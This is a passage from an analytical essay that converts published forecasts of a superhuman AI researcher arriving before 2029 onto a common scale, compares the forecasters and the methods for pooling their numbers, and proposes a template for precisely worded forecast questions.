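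**The reply to Clark** gives a probability of "under 10%", but for a system with near-perfect reliability, which a SAR doesn't need. "Under 10%" could mean anything from 3% to 10%, and the chance that a SAR would be that reliable is perhaps 50% to 90%. Dividing the first range by the second gives a probability of about 3–20% for a SAR.

**Lifland's August forecast** put the chance of an automated coder at 10% by June 2027 and 50% by January 2030. Interpolating to the end of 2028 gives 34% with a straight line and 36% with a constant hazard. An automated coder may not have research taste, so we assume a 50% to 80% chance that, if one exists by then, a SAR does too. Applying the slowdown bridge leaves 14–29%.

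**The AI Futures Project's November forecast** covers the right event, but only for 2027, and states the probability in words. Kokotajlo's "slightly more likely than not" suggests a low value of 51%. Lifland and colleagues also gave 35–65% to AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028. Such AI could do AI research too, so anyone at the top of that range must give at least 65% to a SAR. The high value here is 70%.

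Extending the forecast through 2028 requires an assumed hazard for that year, here 20% to 50%. The low value would suit someone who saw a failure in 2027 as a sign that current methods were missing something. The probability by the end of 2028 is then 61% (1 − 0.49 × 0.8) to 85% (1 − 0.3 × 0.5), and the slowdown bridge lowers this to 52–83%.

**Mowshowitz's** "not so far under 50%" for 2027 could mean 40% to 49%. Applying the same hazards for 2028 and the same slowdown bridge gives 44% to 73%. As a check, he also said it would be surprising but not shocking if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028. If that outcome has a 10% to 30% chance, and something close to a SAR has a 75% to 95% chance of being one, the probability of a SAR by then is 53% to 86% before the slowdown bridge. His 2027 statement gives 52% to 75% before the bridge, so the two statements fit together well.

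**Erdil's** event is the explosion that might follow a SAR, so it is harder to reach than a SAR itself. He traces his disagreement with Kokotajlo mainly to how far each believes in a "software-only singularity", in which better AI keeps accelerating research on a fixed stock of chips. He could therefore think that a SAR is fairly likely and the explosion is not. To allow for this, the conversion uses a range of 40% to 90% for the chance that a SAR sets off the explosion before 2029. His lowest figure is 10% over three years, which gives 7% before 2029 at a constant hazard rate. His highest is 20%. The converted range is 7% to 50%.

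**Christiano's** forecast gives only a minimum for his probability of a SAR before 2029. AI able to overthrow the government would almost certainly be able to do AI research, and his deadline is earlier, so the minimum is 33% without a slowdown and 28% with the low slowdown bridge. A maximum would require guessing how likely he thinks a SAR is if superintelligence does not arrive within the year, because his published number doesn't indicate this.

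| Forecast | Definition | Deadline | Slowdown | SAR before 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to Clark | ÷ 0.9 or 0.5 | None needed | × 0.85 or 1 | 3–20% |
| Lifland, August | × 0.5 or 0.8 | 50% becomes 34% or 36% | × 0.85 or 0.98 | 14–29% |
| Greenblatt, spring | 26% or 30% | None needed | × 0.85 or 0.98 | 22–29% |
| Erdil, November | ÷ 0.9 or 0.4 | 7% or 20% | × 0.85 or 1 | 7–50% |
| Clark, May | × 0.5 or 0.95 | None needed | × 0.85 or 1 | 26–62% |
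| Kokotajlo, August | None needed | None needed | × 0.85 or 0.98 | 43–49% |
| Mowshowitz, November | None needed | 40–49% becomes 52% or 75% | × 0.85 or 0.98 | 44–73% |
| AI Futures Project, November | None needed | 51–70% becomes 61% or 85% | × 0.85 or 0.98 | 52–83% |
| Christiano, November | Minimum only | Minimum only | × 0.85 | At least 28% |

A narrow range in the last column means the published question was close to the target, not that the forecaster was more certain or more likely to be right.

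### Forecasts that can't be converted

METR's survey has the right deadline, but either its event or a SAR could happen before 2029 without the other. Converting the forecast therefore requires guessing the chance of a threefold pace both with a SAR and without one. Suppose one person gave the experts' 20% probability of a threefold pace. If that person puts the chance at 60% with a SAR and 10% without one, the implied probability of a SAR is 20%. Chances of 30% and 2% imply 64%, while 80% and 15% imply 8%. All three pairs are defensible, so the survey provides almost no information about when a SAR will arrive.

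LEAP's 23% is an expected share of votes, not a probability. The platforms' 50% is for AGI, which can mean many things. Sarma and colleagues note that Metaculus alone has criteria for both "weak" and "strong" AGI. Weak AGI might be much easier to achieve than a SAR, and strong AGI, which includes robotics, might be much harder. "By 2030" could also mean by the start or the end of that year.

The survey median of 2047 gives only one point on a probability curve, almost two decades after the target date, so the early part of the curve could have almost any shape. Patel expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, but his forecast can't be converted because he gives no probability and could mean 55% or 90%.

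### How much of the spread remains

Converting the forecasts to one scale doesn't bring them closer together overall. As published, they ranged from under 10% to 60% or more, and the midpoints of the converted ranges run from about 11% to 68%. Some corrections closed a gap between two forecasters, but others revealed one that wasn't visible in the published numbers.

The next table applies the conversion to two pairs of forecasts. It uses the midpoint of each range and treats the reply to Clark as written at the same time as his essay.

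| Gap in percentage points | Clark and the reply | AI Futures Project (November) and Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 50 | 31 |
| With the same definition | 34 | 33 |
| With the same deadline as well | 34 | 45 |
| With the same condition as well | 32 | 42 |
| With the same date of forecast as well | 32 | 18 |

About a third of the gap between Clark's forecast and his critic's came from different definitions. Most of the rest is real disagreement. No choice of values within the ranges closes the gap completely, because Clark's lowest converted forecast is 26% and his critic's highest is 20%.

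For the other pair, the difference in definitions hardly matters. The different deadlines made the two forecasts look closer than they were, since the project's forecast covered 2027 and Greenblatt's covered a period ending a year later. Slowdowns account for three points. The largest correction is for the date of writing, because Greenblatt wrote in spring 2026, months before METR's report on Anthropic.

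That last correction is also the most speculative. Kokotajlo's probability for a SAR before 2029, assuming no slowdown, rose from 50% in August to somewhere between 61% and 85% in November, so his odds rose by a factor of between 1.6 and 5.7. If the news had raised Greenblatt's odds by the same factor, his converted range would go from 22–29% to 30–69%. But he may have reacted quite differently, and the calculation leaves out whatever he learned between spring and August, so only he can bring his forecast up to date.

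Lifland did update his forecast. His converted range was 14–29% in August and 52–83% in November, when he forecast as one of the project's authors. The midpoints differ by 46 points, more than the remaining gap between Clark and his critic. A difference between an August forecast and a November one may therefore reflect their dates rather than a disagreement between forecasters.

Using only the November forecasts reduces the spread of midpoints from 56 points to 39, which is the gap between Erdil and the project's authors. Part of this reduction comes from who happened to publish a number that month. In November, Karthik Tadepalli doubted the rush to earlier dates but did not give a probability for a SAR, so he can't be included in the comparison.

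It is hard to say how much Erdil and the project's authors disagree about a SAR, because the gap is two percentage points between the top of his range and the bottom of theirs, but 76 between the bottom of his and the top of theirs. Asking Erdil for his probability of a SAR would resolve more of this uncertainty than any further work on the bridges.

None of this is evidence that forecasters would agree if they defined their terms. In their review of AGI forecasts, Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

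### Combining several forecasts

Once forecasts answer the same question, a reader may want to pool them into one number. For example, three people might give the same event probabilities of 8%, 20% and 60%.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median | The middle number | 20% |
| Arithmetic mean | (8 + 20 + 60) / 3 | 29% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Cube root of 0.087 × 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.32 | 24% |
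| The same, pushed away from 50% | 0.32^1.5 = 0.18 | 15% |

The odds for a probability p are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25. Pooled odds o convert back to a probability of o / (1 + o).

The median does not depend on how extreme the outer forecasts are. If the lowest forecaster had said 0.1% instead of 8%, the median would stay at 20%, the mean would fall to 27% and the geometric mean of odds would fall to 7%. The geometric mean therefore gives a lot of influence to anyone who is nearly certain. That is sensible if they have a good reason to be so confident, but a very small number typed carelessly can badly distort the result.

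The arithmetic mean is right for a reader who thinks one of the three numbers is correct but has no idea which. Lifland and colleagues pooled their own methods this way in August. Each author assigned weights to three forecasts, one based on time horizons, one on coding uplift and one on revenue, and the model mixed them. If the three methods gave an event 70%, 30% and 20% by some date, and an author weighted them at 50%, 25% and 25%, the mixture would give 47.5%. Doing this for every date produces a curve, and the pooled median is the date at which the curve crosses 50%. That date is generally not the average of the separate medians.

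Medians also may not add up to 100% when a question has more than two possible answers. Suppose three people divide their probability among slow, moderate and rapid progress as 70/20/10, 20/70/10 and 10/20/70. The medians are 20%, 20% and 10%, which add up to 50%. Murphy and colleagues used averages for LEAP's scenario question for this reason.

Pushing a pooled forecast away from 50%, which forecasters call extremising, makes sense when people have different evidence. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each then sees a separate piece of evidence that takes them to 70%. Someone who had seen both should be at 84%, because each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3. But if both had read the same report, the pooled figure should stay at 70%. The November forecasts rely heavily on one report about one company, so there is little reason to extremise them.

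Treating 50% as the neutral point can also push the result in the wrong direction. If both people had started at 10%, and each had separate evidence that took them to 20%, someone with all the evidence should be at 36%. Squaring the odds, which assumes they started at 50%, would give 6%.

None of these methods works when the pooled forecasts answer different questions. The mean of Clark's 60%, Christiano's 33%, Erdil's 20% and the METR superforecasters' 8% is 30%, but this 30% does not apply to any event. If 2028 ended with a SAR at one company, progress at twice its old pace and no superintelligence, Clark's event would have happened and the other three would not have, so there would be no single outcome against which to score the 30%.

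Such an average can also change even if no forecaster changes their mind. Field and colleagues' loose definition, AI that contributes meaningfully to building frontier models, had already been met in 2026. Adding a forecast of 100% for that event raises the average from 30% to 44%.

The converted forecasts can be pooled, but the result depends on all the guesses in the bridges. For the three complete November forecasts (Erdil, Mowshowitz and the project's authors), the low values average 34% and the high values average 69%. These forecasts are three prominent opinions rather than a sample of informed people, and different podcast guests would have given different averages.

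### Disagreement and personal uncertainty

A pooled number also hides how much of the uncertainty comes from disagreement. Murphy and colleagues separated the two for the LEAP questions on which experts could express their uncertainty. Uncertainty within each forecaster accounted for 49% of the total variation, and disagreement between forecasters for 51%. The split follows from a standard formula:

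total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance of the people's means

Suppose one expert expects a SAR in 2029 and another in 2033, each with a standard deviation of two years. The variance within each forecast is 4. The means are each two years from their average, 2031, so the variance between them is also 4. The pooled forecast has a variance of 8 and a standard deviation of 2.8 years. Half of the variance comes from each source, as in the LEAP result.

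If these experts talked until both expected 2031, but each stayed as unsure as before, the variance of their combined forecast would halve, but the standard deviation would fall only from 2.8 years to 2. A reader who trusts one expert and ignores the other will see a range about 30% too narrow.

LEAP's split comes from questions about topics like work hours and benchmark scores, so it may not hold for the feedback loop. For a yes-or-no event, disagreement usually accounts for a smaller share of the variance. With forecasts of 8%, 20% and 60%, it accounts for 0.049 of a total variance of 0.207, or 24%. For the midpoints of the three November forecasts, it accounts for about 11%. If Erdil, Mowshowitz and the project's authors all settled on 50%, they would no longer disagree, but they would still be maximally uncertain about whether a SAR will arrive before 2029.

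### What a forecast should state

Most of the bridges above would be unnecessary if forecasters published a few more facts with each number:

1. **The event**, with a rule for judging borderline cases and a named judge or source.
2. **Whose AI counts**: one named company, the leading company or any company.
3. **The deadline** as a full date, such as "before 1 January 2029".
4. **The probability itself**, ideally for several deadlines, including the chance that the event never happens. A forecaster who gives a single year should say whether it is a median or a mode, a distinction that Kokotajlo and colleagues had to add to *AI 2027* afterwards.
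5. **Any condition**, the probability that the condition holds and the forecast if it fails.
6. **The date of the forecast**, and the previous figure if this one replaces it.
7. **The method**: a model's raw output, an adjusted output or judgement. A group should give its size, its pooling rule and the individual answers.
8. **Stakes and private evidence.** Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board when he gave his forecast, though he spoke as a private citizen, and readers may want to know that.

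A question about the target event could be worded like this:

**Will any AI company have a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) before 00:00 UTC on 1 January 2029?** The answer is "yes" if at least three of five named judges conclude that, on some date before the deadline, a company's AI could have replaced its human researchers. This means that the AI, working without them for six months, would have improved the company's models at least as much as an equal number of the world's best researchers using no AI from after 2020, with both having the company's actual supply of compute. An arrival before this question opened counts, and the company need not actually remove its researchers. The judges have no stake in the result, have confidential access to at least three leading companies and publish their votes by 1 July 2029. If a company refuses access, they decide on the evidence they have. Forecasters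 first give an unconditional probability of "yes". They then give the probability that a legal or voluntary halt to frontier research, lasting at least 60 days, begins at the leading company before the deadline and before any SAR exists. Finally, they give their probability of "yes" with such a halt and without one.

A complete answer can be short: "My probability is 42%, based on judgement, as of 5 December 2026. I put the chance of a halt at 25%. My probability is 24% with a halt and 48% without one. I own no shares in an AI company and have seen no unpublished results." Readers can check that the probabilities are consistent, since 0.25 × 24% + 0.75 × 48% = 42%.
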